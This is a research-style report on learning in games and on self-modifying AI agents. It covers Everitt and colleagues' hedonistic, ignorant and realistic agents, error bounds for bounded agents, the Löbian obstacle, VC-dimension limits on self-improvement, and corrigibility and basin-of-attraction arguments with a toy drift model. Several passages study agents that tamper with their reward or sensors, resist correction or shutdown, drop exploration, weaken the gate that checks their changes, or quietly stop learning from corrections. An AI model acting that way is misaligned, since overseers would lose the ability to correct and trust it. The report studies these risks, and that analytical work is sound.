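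One of their proofs uses a game by James Jordan, in which three players each choose between two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In equilibrium, all three choose each action with probability ½. Suppose player 1 starts choosing one action with probability 0.51 while the others stay at ½. A slight change to player 3's payoffs alone would make this the equilibrium, and player 1 would then have to stay at 0.51. Player 1's rule doesn't use player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay at 0.51 in the original game. The same is true of the other players, so nobody directly corrects their own deviation.

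Near the equilibrium, a matrix of rates J describes the motion, with one row and column per player. Its diagonal entries show how each player's deviation affects that player's own motion, and the argument shows that they are all zero. If λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are the eigenvalues of J, which determine how fast deviations grow or shrink, then

$$\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3=\operatorname{tr}J=0$$

Stability requires all three to have negative real parts, but then they could not add up to zero.

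Uncoupled learners can still reach equilibrium in some classes of games, such as two-player zero-sum games. In *Deep Learning to Collude*, Possnig studies independent learning programs, such as competing firms' pricing algorithms, that play repeated games without information about each other's payoffs or actions. He links their learning to a differential equation. The programs have some chance of settling at or very near an equilibrium that is stable under this equation, but they cannot settle at an unstable one. They may also end up in a cycle. So the details of the algorithms and the market can determine whether firms learn to keep prices high.

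### What randomness and memory add

The 2003 theorem doesn't apply if players can act at random and remember earlier rounds. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006), every player sees all past actions but knows only their own payoffs, and the players' rules for choosing actions don't change over time. If players can recall only the last round, no uncoupled rule guarantees that they will reach a pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) in every game that has one.

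Players who remember only the last two rounds can settle on a pure equilibrium if the game has one. If those two rounds were identical and a player's own action was the best reply to the others, the player repeats it. Otherwise the player picks an action at random. Once an equilibrium happens to occur twice in a row, everyone repeats it forever. If the actions that occur twice in a row are not an equilibrium, at least one player has a better reply and picks at random again. With ten players who have two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, this process takes roughly a million rounds, and with twenty players it takes about a trillion.

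Games without a pure equilibrium require players to randomise, so Hart and Mas-Colell use epsilon-equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. For any ε and any limit on the size of payoffs, players who recall a large enough fixed number of recent rounds can make their long-run frequencies of play converge to an epsilon-equilibrium. But for small enough ε, no finite recall can guarantee that the probabilities with which they choose actions in each round converge to an epsilon-equilibrium.

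The obstacle is that such players remember only the last R rounds. Any possible run of R identical rounds will therefore keep recurring by chance. After such a run, a player might be in a game where it should still randomise, or in one where it should always take the same action. If its own payoffs are the same in both games, the player cannot tell them apart.

A player with finite memory can choose which past play to remember. Hart and Mas-Colell have each player store a block of past play, test whether its frequencies form an epsilon-equilibrium, and stop updating the memory once they do. The player then randomizes its actions according to the stored frequencies. With probability one, the action probabilities in every round converge to an epsilon-equilibrium. The players are bounded agents in the strict sense because they have finitely many internal states and deterministic updates.

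Such a machine could be built, but its search would be impractically slow. For two players with two actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, blocks of 40 rounds are enough for an epsilon-equilibrium with ε = 0.2. Each player then needs only 162 bits to store 81 rounds. The search ends only when random play repeats a whole block exactly, and the chance of this is about one in 10²⁴ each time. At a billion rounds a second, the search would take tens of millions of years.

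### Knowing everyone's payoffs is not always enough

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the assumption that rules are uncoupled and show that in one game with three actions per player, no rule of the kind they study converges, in either continuous or discrete time. These rules are deterministic, continuous functions of the current strategies, and they leave players in place at every Nash equilibrium. Convergence requires a continuous measure of distance from equilibrium that falls steadily whenever play is not at an equilibrium and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other.

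The equilibria of this game form a closed loop, while the space of all strategies has no holes. The points in that space therefore cannot all move steadily into a narrow band around the loop, because that would continuously deform a space without a hole into one with a hole. A drumskin cannot shrink onto its rim without tearing for the same reason.

The result is limited because it relies on a loop of equilibria, and almost all games have only isolated equilibria. Milionis and colleagues give a rule that converges in all games with isolated equilibria by picking one equilibrium and moving every player straight towards it. They also extend the impossibility to approximate equilibria for a non-negligible set of games, but only if the rule must stay put at every approximate equilibrium.

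According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026), the obstacle to reaching an equilibrium in ordinary games is computation. To move straight towards an equilibrium, the players must first find one, and no known method does this efficiently in every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule that converges in every game must have steps that cannot be computed efficiently, unless equilibria can be found efficiently. They prove this for two families of rules under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, but the general conjecture is open.

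*From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* suggests describing where play ends up by a set of states instead of a single equilibrium. The set contains the states to which play can keep returning if arbitrarily small errors may disturb it. Play under any deterministic, continuous learning rule approaches such a set, but players in it may go on changing their strategies forever.

### A grain of truth

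Players can also try to learn each other's strategies. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players in a game that repeats forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees everyone's actions, and chooses the best reply to their beliefs about the others' strategies. These beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. In that case, the players eventually predict each other almost perfectly, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

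When two players use fictitious play in matching pennies, each predicts roughly like a Bayesian who believes the other tosses a coin with the same bias every round. Neither player does this, so both models are misspecified. Each predicts heads with a probability near ½ even while the other shows the same side thousands of times in a row.

It is hard to find a set of strategies that avoids this. Suppose two players each consider the same hundred simple strategies. The best reply to a mixture of these may have to keep track of which ones the evidence has ruled out, so it may not be among the hundred. Adding it to the set changes the mixture and therefore the best reply. Including every computable strategy doesn't help, because the best reply to a mixture of all of them is in general not computable.

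Reflective oracles are one solution. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. When asked whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, it answers yes if that is true, and no if the program outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. Otherwise it may answer at random.

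A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½. The oracle is allowed to answer at random in that case, so there is no contradiction.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) considers all the strategies that a program with access to a reflective oracle could carry out. This set includes every computable strategy and best replies to mixtures of strategies in the set. Players can therefore assign positive probability to each other's actual strategies, even while reasoning about each other. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds that the optimal strategies found this way are usually random, because they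 depend on the oracle's random answers.

A Bayesian player in an unknown game may never try an action it wrongly believes to be bad, so predicting the other players is not enough. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. They show that such players approach epsilon-equilibria in any unknown computable environment. But as with asymptotic optimality, a player that has fallen into a trap while exploring may still count as playing well.

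No machine can contain a reflective oracle, so these players can't be built exactly. Wyeth and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, develop a version for games where players may move in turn and have incomplete information. Their strategies are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can calculate a sequence of guesses that approaches the right action probabilities. A real computer could run this program for any finite time, but there is in general no way to compute how close the current guess is. If two players acted on early guesses, their models of each other might be inconsistent, and the theorems would not guarantee play near an equilibrium.

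## Agents that can modify themselves

In all the examples so far, an agent could change its policy, but the rule for changing it was fixed. An agent that can alter its own program can change that rule too. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that damages its computer by running into a rock. An agent might also change itself indirectly, for instance by influencing the people who maintain it.

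Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a rational agent would protect its goals from being changed. A robot that wants clean floors can expect more clean floors if its future self wants them too, so its current goal gives it a reason not to change that goal. If Omohundro is right, an agent that starts out aligned has its own reason to stay aligned, but an agent with the wrong goals has the same reason to keep them.

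### Three ways to judge a modification

Everitt and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. In their model, at every step the agent acts in the world and chooses the policy or utility function it will use from the next step on. A utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history, and the agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of these numbers. The model lets the agent make any modification at any time, which exaggerates what a real machine could do.

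Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model, because a Q-learner keeps to one rule even as its table changes.

The value of taking action a after history h is

$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,u(h')+\gamma\,V^{\pi}(h')\,\bigr]$$

where h′ is the history after the action and the next observation, u is the utility function and V^π is the value of following policy π from then on. If an action can change both u and π, the designer has to decide which version of each belongs in the formula. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that differ only in this choice.

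| Agent | Utility function in the formula | Policy in the formula | Attitude to modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | future | current or future | seeks it |
| Ignorant | current | current | indifferent |
| Realistic | current | future | avoids harmful changes |

Suppose a robot gets a utility of 0.6 per step from cleaning, for a discounted total of 6 at γ = 0.9. It then discovers a command that sets its utility to 1 in every situation. A hedonistic robot judges the future by the utility function it will have then, so it values giving the command at 10, the highest possible total, and does so. Afterwards all actions are equally good by its new utility function, and it may never clean again. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case such an agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, and could be hard to stop.

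The ignorant robot uses its current utility function but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, however it modifies itself. It expects 6 whether or not it runs the command, so it may wreck its own program by accident. The realistic robot also uses its current utility function, but it predicts what the modified robot would do. If the modified robot would stand still, the command is worth only the 0.6 from the current step, so the robot doesn't run it.

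Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it installs also acts optimally by the original utility function. Installing a worse successor has the same immediate effect on the world as keeping the present policy, but the successor would do worse after at least one observation the agent considers possible. Installing it therefore has a lower expected value, so an optimal agent does not do it. The same reasoning applies to each later policy in turn.

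Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent. Bill Hibbard's earlier result, from 2012, is less reassuring. It shows that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but this is also true of ignorant agents, which have other optimal policies that modify themselves disastrously.

The theorem does not rule out several dangers. A realistic agent may install a successor that would behave badly in situations it never expects to reach. It may also tamper with its sensors or with whatever produces its reward, because that does not change its utility function. If the designers got the utility function wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns may turn itself into one that no longer learns.

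Realistic agents may also remove their own exploration, since random actions usually lower expected utility. A Q-learner that could rewrite itself might therefore drop the exploration that its convergence guarantee depends on.

### Four kinds of imperfection

No bounded agent can always find the best action in a complex environment. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, therefore keep the model of policy modification but allow the agent small errors. They calculate how much value the agent may lose from a later time t onwards, with discounting starting at t rather than at the beginning. No agent can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

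An ε-optimizer makes choices worth at most ε less than the best available one. The other three agents optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. An ε-misaligned agent's utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step. An ε-ignorant agent misjudges the probability of any set of possible next observations by up to ε. An impatient agent uses a discount factor γ lower than the correct one, γ₀.

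| Agent | Largest loss at time t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimizer | the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |
| ε-misaligned | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| ε-ignorant | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | about 1.65 |
| Impatient | about (2γ₀ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ₀), with k = −1/log₂ γ | about 87, if γ₀ = 0.99 |

The examples use γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. (The paper prints the exponent k without its minus sign, which would give an impossible loss of more than 100.)

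If an agent's utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step, the error adds up to at most 0.1 over the discounted future. The agent may overrate a bad plan by 0.1 and underrate the best plan by 0.1, so it can lose at most 0.2. Suppose one job is worth 1 per step and another 0.98, but the agent rates both at 0.99. It may then always do the worse job and lose exactly 0.2.

A wrong belief can do more damage when one unexpected event can spoil everything that follows. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step until a fragile part breaks. The smooth route never breaks the part, and the rough route breaks it 2 per cent of the time, but the robot believes the risk is 1 per cent on both, so it has no reason to prefer the smooth one. If it always takes the rough route, it loses about 1.5 out of a possible 10.

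The impatient robot may make an even worse choice. At a discount factor of 0.9, seven steps at full utility followed by nothing are worth 5.2, while seven steps of nothing followed by full utility forever are worth 4.8, so the robot chooses the first option. At the correct discount factor of 0.99, the first option is worth 7 and the second is worth 93.

These three bounds do not depend on t. An agent that optimises perfectly using slightly wrong knowledge also judges its successors perfectly by that knowledge, so by Everitt and colleagues' theorem it never installs a worse one. Self-modification therefore adds no further loss. But the bounds can still be large. At γ = 0.99, the bound for a belief error of 0.01 is 99.5 out of a possible 100, and the robot on the rough route loses about two-thirds of the maximum. An aligned agent with a slightly wrong model could therefore perform badly from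 the start.

The damage can also occur when the errors in the utility function don't all point the worst way. Tětek and colleagues also consider random errors, with each value equally likely to be too high or too low. In their example, the expected loss is still 0.05, a quarter of the bound of 0.2.

### How an early error can grow

The bound for the ε-optimizer is different because it rises exponentially with time. Let π₁ be the agent's first policy and πₜ the one it uses at time t. Their central theorem (Theorem 7 in the paper) states that if the agent is an ε-optimizer at the start, then

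$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Q(h,\pi_1)-Q(h,\pi_t)\,\bigr]\ \le\ \min\Bigl(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigr)$$

where h is the history before step t. The left side is the average amount the agent loses at time t by using its current policy instead of going back to its first one.

We can see why by comparing the agent with a second one that acts the same until time t and then restores the original policy. If this loss is d, the second agent does better by d, measured from time t. Measured from the start, a gain at time t has a weight of γᵗ⁻¹, so the second agent's advantage is d × γᵗ⁻¹. An ε-optimizer's plan is at most ε worse than any other, so d × γᵗ⁻¹ can't exceed ε, and d can't exceed ε/γᵗ⁻¹. The other limit, 1/(1 − γ), is the largest loss possible.

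With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the permitted loss is 0.026 at step 10, 0.21 at step 30 and 5.0 at step 60, and it reaches its maximum of 10 at step 67. With γ = 0.99, it grows more slowly and reaches its maximum of 100 at step 918. A more short-sighted agent can therefore deteriorate sooner, because it gives less weight to later steps. If ε is 0, the permitted loss is 0 at every step, which matches Everitt and colleagues' result.

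The theorem limits only the average loss over possible histories. A particular agent may lose everything much earlier. Suppose that a robot's first observation is a rare signal with probability 0.001, and that the robot installs a successor that works normally without the signal but does nothing forever after it. From the start, this costs at most 0.001 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.009, so the robot is still an ε-optimizer. One robot in a thousand nevertheless fails completely at the second step. (Tětek and colleagues give essentially this example, but they exchange the rare and the common observation, which would make the initial loss far too large.)

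### The robot that stops at step 67

Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact by constructing an agent that comes within a factor of γ of it. In an example with a robot, working earns 1 per step and standing still earns 0. Each version of the robot's program installs the next, so version n runs at step n. Versions 1 to 66 work, and all later versions stand still.

The loss after step 66, discounted to the start, is worth 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, so version 1 is an ε-optimizer. But from step 67 on, the robot loses all the utility it could have earned.

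This robot works perfectly for 66 steps and then stops completely, so its behaviour doesn't show the gradual misalignment that Tětek and colleagues describe. The gap between the value of the robot's future and the best possible value does grow exponentially, reaching 3.5 at step 57 and 9 at step 66, while the robot is still working.

The robot doesn't need to modify itself to fail, either. In this model a policy may depend on the whole history, so a single unchanging policy could be "work for 66 steps, then stand still". It would be just as close to optimal at the start and would fail at the same step. Tětek and colleagues state that the guarantee for an agent without self-modification stays the same over time. This holds if the agent is an ε-optimizer after every history, but their theorem on combined imperfections assumes that only for the empty history, before the agent has acted.

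So the loss grows mainly because the agent is required to be near-optimal only once. Self-modification matters because it makes that assumption more natural. Designers can examine the first version of a program but may never see the later ones.

### What would keep later versions near-optimal

The second version of the robot narrowly fails the original standard of being within 0.01 of the best possible plan. When it takes over, the robot's eventual stop is one step closer, so the loss from stopping is 0.0106 instead of 0.0096. For version 40, the loss is 0.58. If every version had to meet that standard when it took over, the loss could never exceed 0.01, by the definition of an ε-optimizer.

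Each new version has to be compared with a fixed standard rather than with the version before it. If every version could be 0.01 worse than its predecessor, the losses could add up to the full 10 after 1,000 changes. The comparison also has to give later steps the weight they will have when they arrive.

The agent's objective does not provide such a check. At γ = 0.9, everything from step 67 onwards is worth less than 0.01 to the robot at the start, so an error of 0.01 can be consistent with any outcome after that. Tětek and colleagues point out that this is harmless if the designers care just as little about the distant future. But designers may introduce a discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, in which case the robot's indifference to those later steps is a side effect of limiting computation.

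Restoring an old version of the agent can help. Tětek and colleagues prove that restoring the first version loses at most ε wherever that version would still be an ε-optimizer. If someone reinstalled version 1 of the robot every 50 steps, the robot would work forever, because each reinstallation restarts the sequence. Reinstalling would not help with the single policy that counts steps in its history unless the operator also erased that history. The agent also has to permit the restoration, and Everitt and colleagues expect realistic agents to resist changes to their goals.

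Tětek and colleagues do not model any way for people to correct the agent. They also consider only the worst case and do not claim that agents will usually deteriorate like this. They suspect that other realistic models of error would produce similar growth in losses, but have not proved it. An agent that knew its own error rate might be more cautious about changing itself, but its reasoning about that error would be subject to the same error. Whether an actual learner would drift this way or correct small departures as it goes depends on dynamics that a worst-case bound does not describe.

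### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

One way to enforce a standard is to require a proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Everitt and colleagues use as an example, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. If every version did this correctly, a robot could never install a successor that was due to stop working. But an agent that tries to prove its successor's reasoning is reliable faces a logical difficulty.

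In a 2013 paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what they called tiling agents, which approve the construction of successors built on the same principles, as identical tiles can cover a floor. Suppose a robot acts only if it can prove in some formal theory T that the action is safe. The robot is considering whether to install a faster successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule.

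The robot can't examine each of the successor's future actions, because it does not know what situations the successor will meet. It needs a general argument. It can show that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe. To conclude that the action really is safe, it also needs to prove

$$\Box S\rightarrow S$$

where S is the statement "this action is safe" and □S means "T proves S". This looks harmless, since anyone who relies on T presumably thinks that what it proves is true. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this formula only if it can already prove S itself. The robot can therefore trust only those of its successor's conclusions that it could reach on its own. This is the Löbian obstacle.

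This follows from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □S → S, and add to T the assumption that S is false. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove S. It therefore proves its own consistency, since it could be inconsistent only if T proved S. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent, so T proves S.

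A robot can avoid the obstacle by using a stronger theory than its successor. For example, it could reason in T together with the assumption that whatever T proves is true, and install a successor that reasons in T alone. But that successor faces the same problem and must give the next version a still weaker theory. A robot that started with a hundred nested assumptions of this kind could approve a hundred successors, each less able to justify changes than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this weakening in simple settings, but left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to approve a successor.

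Logical inductors, which set prices on mathematical statements, provide a weaker form of trust. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor roughly defers to its own future prices. For example, its present price for a statement, conditional on its price being above $0.90 on some later day, is at least about $0.90. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the trust is only approximate. But this guarantee also holds only in the limit, and it doesn't establish whether a successor with a different program will choose good actions.

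The obstacle limits what an agent can prove about the result of modifying itself, but it does not prevent the modification. An agent that required such proofs might refuse useful changes. Without that requirement, it would have to rely on other evidence, such as tests.

### Changes that outrun the evidence

Tests also have limits when an agent can enlarge the set of rules it can learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study a learner that predicts labels from examples, as a robot might learn from labelled photographs which floors are dirty. The learner can change the family of prediction rules it considers, but only if it can prove that the change immediately increases its utility, which may depend on how well its predictions fit the examples so far.

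The relevant measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose the robot has one measurement of dirt and calls a floor dirty whenever some polynomial in that measurement is positive. Polynomials of degree d can label any d + 1 different measurements in every possible way, but no larger number, so their VC dimension is d + 1. With 1,000 examples and polynomials of degree 999, the robot can fit any labels perfectly, even random ones.

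Wang and colleagues combine all the families that the agent might adopt under its decision rule into one. Write G for this combined set of prediction rules. Their theorem is that an agent can reliably learn from G, whatever the distribution of the examples, if and only if

$$\mathrm{VC}(G)\le K\quad\text{for some finite }K$$

Reliable learning means that some fixed number of examples is enough to come close to the best rule in G with high probability.

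If the VC dimension of G is at most K, the errors measured on m examples are close to the true errors for all rules in G at once. The largest gap is roughly proportional to √(K/m), plus a term for the desired confidence. A rule that does best on the examples is therefore nearly the best in G overall.

If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough. For any number, say 1,000, there are twice as many inputs that the rules in G can label in every possible way. If these 2,000 inputs are labeled at random and the examples are drawn from them, the learner sees at most half the inputs and can only guess the labels of the rest. On average it gets at least a quarter of the 2,000 wrong, although some rule in G gets them all right.

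An earlier version of the paper required only a separate limit on each family, which is not enough. For example, a robot might work in a building with infinitely many rooms, where each version of the robot contains one fixed list of rooms to clean. A single list can't label a room in two ways, so each version has a VC dimension of 0. But if the robot can reach every finite list by modifying itself, the combined family can label any finite set of rooms in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite.

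An agent crosses the boundary if a richer family is always available and its utility always rewards switching to it. Wang and colleagues show that if each change adds at least 1 to the VC dimension without worsening the fit, an agent whose utility includes a bonus for capacity will accept changes forever. They do not claim that every utility function leads to this, but an agent without the bonus may also cross the boundary if nothing prevents its capacity from growing.

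The theorem is essentially the classical result on VC dimension applied to the combined family. It concerns demanding guarantees, which must hold for every possible distribution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise much better than such guarantees would predict. Weaker guarantees are also possible. For example, a learner choosing among polynomials of every degree can still succeed if the number of examples it needs is allowed to depend on the degree of the true rule.

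The condition always holds for an agent that is bounded in the strict sense of Abel and colleagues. An agent with n agent states can represent at most n prediction rules, and n rules have a VC dimension of at most log₂ n. The VC dimension of the Q-learning robot with 65 bits of state could therefore never exceed 65, however the robot rewrote itself within that memory. But a network with a billion 16-bit weights could have a VC dimension as high as 16 billion, which is far too high to guarantee anything from a million examples. In practice, a useful guarantee depends on how the VC dimension compares with the amount of data.

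Too little memory can also prevent learning. Wang and colleagues consider a learner that has to find a cut-off among all the whole numbers. The family of possible cut-offs has a VC dimension of only 1, but a machine with a fixed number of states can store only finitely many cut-offs, so it will fail on some.

### A gate for self-modification

Wang and colleagues propose two conditions for accepting a change. The new family must lie within a larger family that the designers fixed in advance and whose VC dimension is at most K. The new rule must also reduce error on a separate set of validation examples by at least 2e + τ, where e is the largest likely difference between measured and true error, and τ is a margin the designers choose.

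The measured error may be too high by up to e for the old rule and too low by up to e for the new one. A measured improvement of 2e + τ therefore means, with high probability, a true improvement of at least τ. This also limits the number of changes. If the robot starts with an error of 30 per cent, the best rule in the fixed family has an error of 10 per cent, and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes. The agent then stops modifying itself, which is a form of convergence, though the limit on changes doesn't show when the last one will happen.

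The drawback is that the agent must reject small improvements. If K is 100, the allowed probability of failure is 1 per cent and the constant in the formula is 1, a million validation examples give an e of about one percentage point. The robot can then accept only changes that reduce the measured error by at least about three percentage points.

The guarantee assumes the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. An agent that acts in the world influences what it sees, so it would need a different analysis. The gate also checks only prediction accuracy, so a robot could pass it every time while becoming better at predicting something its designers never wanted it to use.

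The agent must also be unable to weaken the gate. Otherwise, it might do so whenever the gate blocked a change that would benefit the agent, and a second gate protecting the first would itself need protection. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or allowing only changes to it that preserve the limit on capacity, but they do not claim to have solved this regress. The last option would also require the agent to certify that a modified gate will evaluate changes correctly, and if it had to prove this in general, it could face the Löbian obstacle again.

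### Keeping an agent open to correction

Tětek and colleagues leave out human correction, which could limit the damage from a bad modification, but only if the modified agent still learns from corrections. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that an agent could lose the ability to learn from corrections while still behaving well. They describe a learner that updates on both task rewards and human corrections, and repeatedly changes its update rule to give corrections less weight. If each change halved that weight, ten changes would reduce it to less than a thousandth of its original value, and ordinary tests of the agent's work might not detect the loss.

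An agent is called teachable if it can still learn from corrections after any sequence of modifications it can make to itself in use. One proposed test gives the agent a fixed set of corrections and measures how much its behaviour changes, including in cases the corrections did not cover. This can detect a loss of teachability that a test of current behaviour would miss. The test has to be repeated after later modifications, and it works only if the agent treats test corrections the same way as real ones.

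There is little evidence so far. The 2025 paper, in its current version, has no experiments, and the 2026 paper has only a small one with artificial data. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier up to a limit on the sum of its step sizes, then compared it with one trained well beyond the limit. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. The gap between test loss and training loss rose from 0.030 to 0.058, but this increase is smaller than either of the reported spreads, 0.034 and 0.037.

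After the same set of corrections, the classifier within the limit improved by 0.0050 on new data and the other by 0.0044, with spreads of 0.0039 and 0.0033. Both differences are in the direction the argument predicts, but they are smaller than the spreads. The experiment does not test the theorem about capacity, because neither classifier modified itself and both used the same family of rules throughout.

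## Whether small departures from alignment are corrected or grow

Tětek and colleagues' bound allows a small error to grow exponentially because nothing in their model corrects it. A more hopeful view is that alignment has a basin of attraction, a set of starting points from which a system settles into the same state. An agent inside the basin would be close enough to aligned to help people find and fix its remaining faults, so it would become more aligned over time.

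### The argument for a basin

Paul Christiano's 2017 essay "Corrigibility" argues that small departures from alignment can be corrected if the agent is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it and helps them do so. Suppose a cleaning robot wrongly believes that its users want their desks cleared every night. If it is trying to do what they want, it has a reason to tell them what it is doing and to stop when they object, since they want that too. They can then correct its mistake about the desks. Christiano concluded that designers need to get the agent into a broad range of corrigible designs, rather than hit a narrow target, and avoid anything that might push it out of that range.

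In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, Roger Dearnaley extends the argument. He notes that value learners, which are agents that treat human values as something they still have to find out, have a basin of attraction by design. He argues that any sufficiently capable agent close to full alignment would turn itself into a value learner, because it could work out that it needed to or read the suggestion in the alignment literature.

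Dearnaley sets three requirements. First, the agent must be willing to change its goals and stay willing after many changes. Second, it must steer those changes towards what people want, so it has to care about this as well as know it. Third, the changes must bring it closer to alignment overall without taking it out of the basin on the way. He compares meeting the last requirement to a large scientific research project, so the agent would have to be capable enough to contribute to one.

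Willingness to change is a hard condition to meet, because an agent that judges changes by its current goals, like the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues, will resist correction unless those goals already include accepting it.

Dearnaley argues that an agent should see its goals as a fallible attempt to carry out its makers' intentions. A constructed object, he says, gets its purpose from whoever made it, whereas an animal's purpose comes from evolution. An AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended, or should have intended, needs repair in the same sense as a beaver's dam with a hole in it.

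### Objections and replies

An agent could accept this account of its purpose and still not care. People who know that evolution shaped their desires because those desires helped spread their genes still use contraception. Dearnaley grants that an agent must already be approximately aligned to care what people want. The argument therefore doesn't show that a badly misaligned agent would reform itself, and the size of the basin depends on how much an agent must care before it would do so.

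Another objection is that an agent may lose its willingness to be corrected. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an agent unsure of what people want can have a reason to let them stop it. Suppose a robot thinks that clearing a desk is worth +1 to its users with probability p and −1 otherwise. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 2p − 1. If it asks first, and the users refuse exactly when they would dislike the result, the expected value is p. Asking is therefore worth 1 − p more than going ahead, and this advantage shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain that its users want the desk cleared.

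If asking lowers the robot's payoff by 0.05, for instance because it takes time, the robot stops asking once it is more than 95 per cent sure that the users want the desk cleared. This is harmless if the robot is right. But the Bayesian agent that watched a fair coin with two wrong hypotheses became more than 99.9 per cent sure of each in turn. A robot that learned people's wishes with a similarly wrong model would stop asking even though its evidence favoured neither answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky called the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Christiano's version of the argument avoids part of this problem. His agent accepts correction because its users want to be able to correct it, whether or not it expects to learn anything. But the agent must have learned that wish correctly.

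Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, doubts that alignment would last even if designers achieved it. A generally intelligent agent would have to keep learning throughout its life, and he argues that this could erase any "factory settings" for good behaviour, either gradually or by the agent's own choice. He thinks people can expect at most bounded alignment, meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

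This objection and Dearnaley's argument both start from the fact that the agent is open to changing its goals. The agent can improve them, but experience can also make them worse. Whether they get better or worse overall depends on how fast each process works.

### A toy model with a tipping point

A toy model makes the disagreement more precise. It is original to this report, and its numbers are chosen for convenience, not fitted to data. Let d be an agent's misalignment, from 0 for fully aligned to 1 for fully misaligned. At each step, learning and other influences add a drift r, and correction removes 0.1d(1 − d):

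$$d_{t+1}=d_t+r-0.1\,d_t(1-d_t)$$

Correction grows with d at first, because people have more to correct. The factor 1 − d reflects the assumption that a more misaligned agent accepts less correction. Correction is strongest at d = 0.5, where it removes 0.025 per step.

If r is 0.016, drift and correction balance at d = 0.2 and at d = 0.8. The balance at 0.2 is stable, because correction exceeds drift just above it and is weaker than drift just below it, so an agent on either side moves back. Small deviations shrink by about 6 per cent per step, and an agent that starts fully aligned takes 44 steps to reach 0.19. The balance at 0.8 is unstable, and small deviations from it grow by about 6 per cent per step. An agent at 0.79 slowly returns towards 0.2, while an agent at 0.81 becomes fully misaligned in 48 steps, although its first step adds only 0.0006.

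Without drift, every agent below 1 approaches full alignment, as in the strongest form of the basin argument. With any constant positive drift, the best possible outcome in the model is a stable point above 0, which is closer to Minai's bounded alignment. More drift moves the two points towards each other. They are at 0.4 and 0.6 when r = 0.024, and neither exists when r is above 0.025, because drift then exceeds correction at every level of departure.

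Reducing the drift later may not help. An agent that has reached d = 0.85 keeps getting worse at r = 0.016 and would recover only if r fell below about 0.0128. The tipping point exists only because the agent can refuse correction. If people could correct the agent whether or not it cooperated, so that correction removed 0.1d, an agent with r = 0.016 would settle at d = 0.16 from any starting point.

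Applying such a model requires measuring how fast an agent drifts when nobody corrects it and how much correction it accepts at several levels of misalignment. These need to include levels far from where it normally operates, because watching a well-behaved agent shows only the difference between drift and correction near one level, not where the tipping point is. The size of random shocks also matters, because one large shock could carry an agent from 0.2 past 0.8. All of these measurements need a scale for misalignment, and a single number is probably too simple, since an agent can be honest but careless with other people's property.

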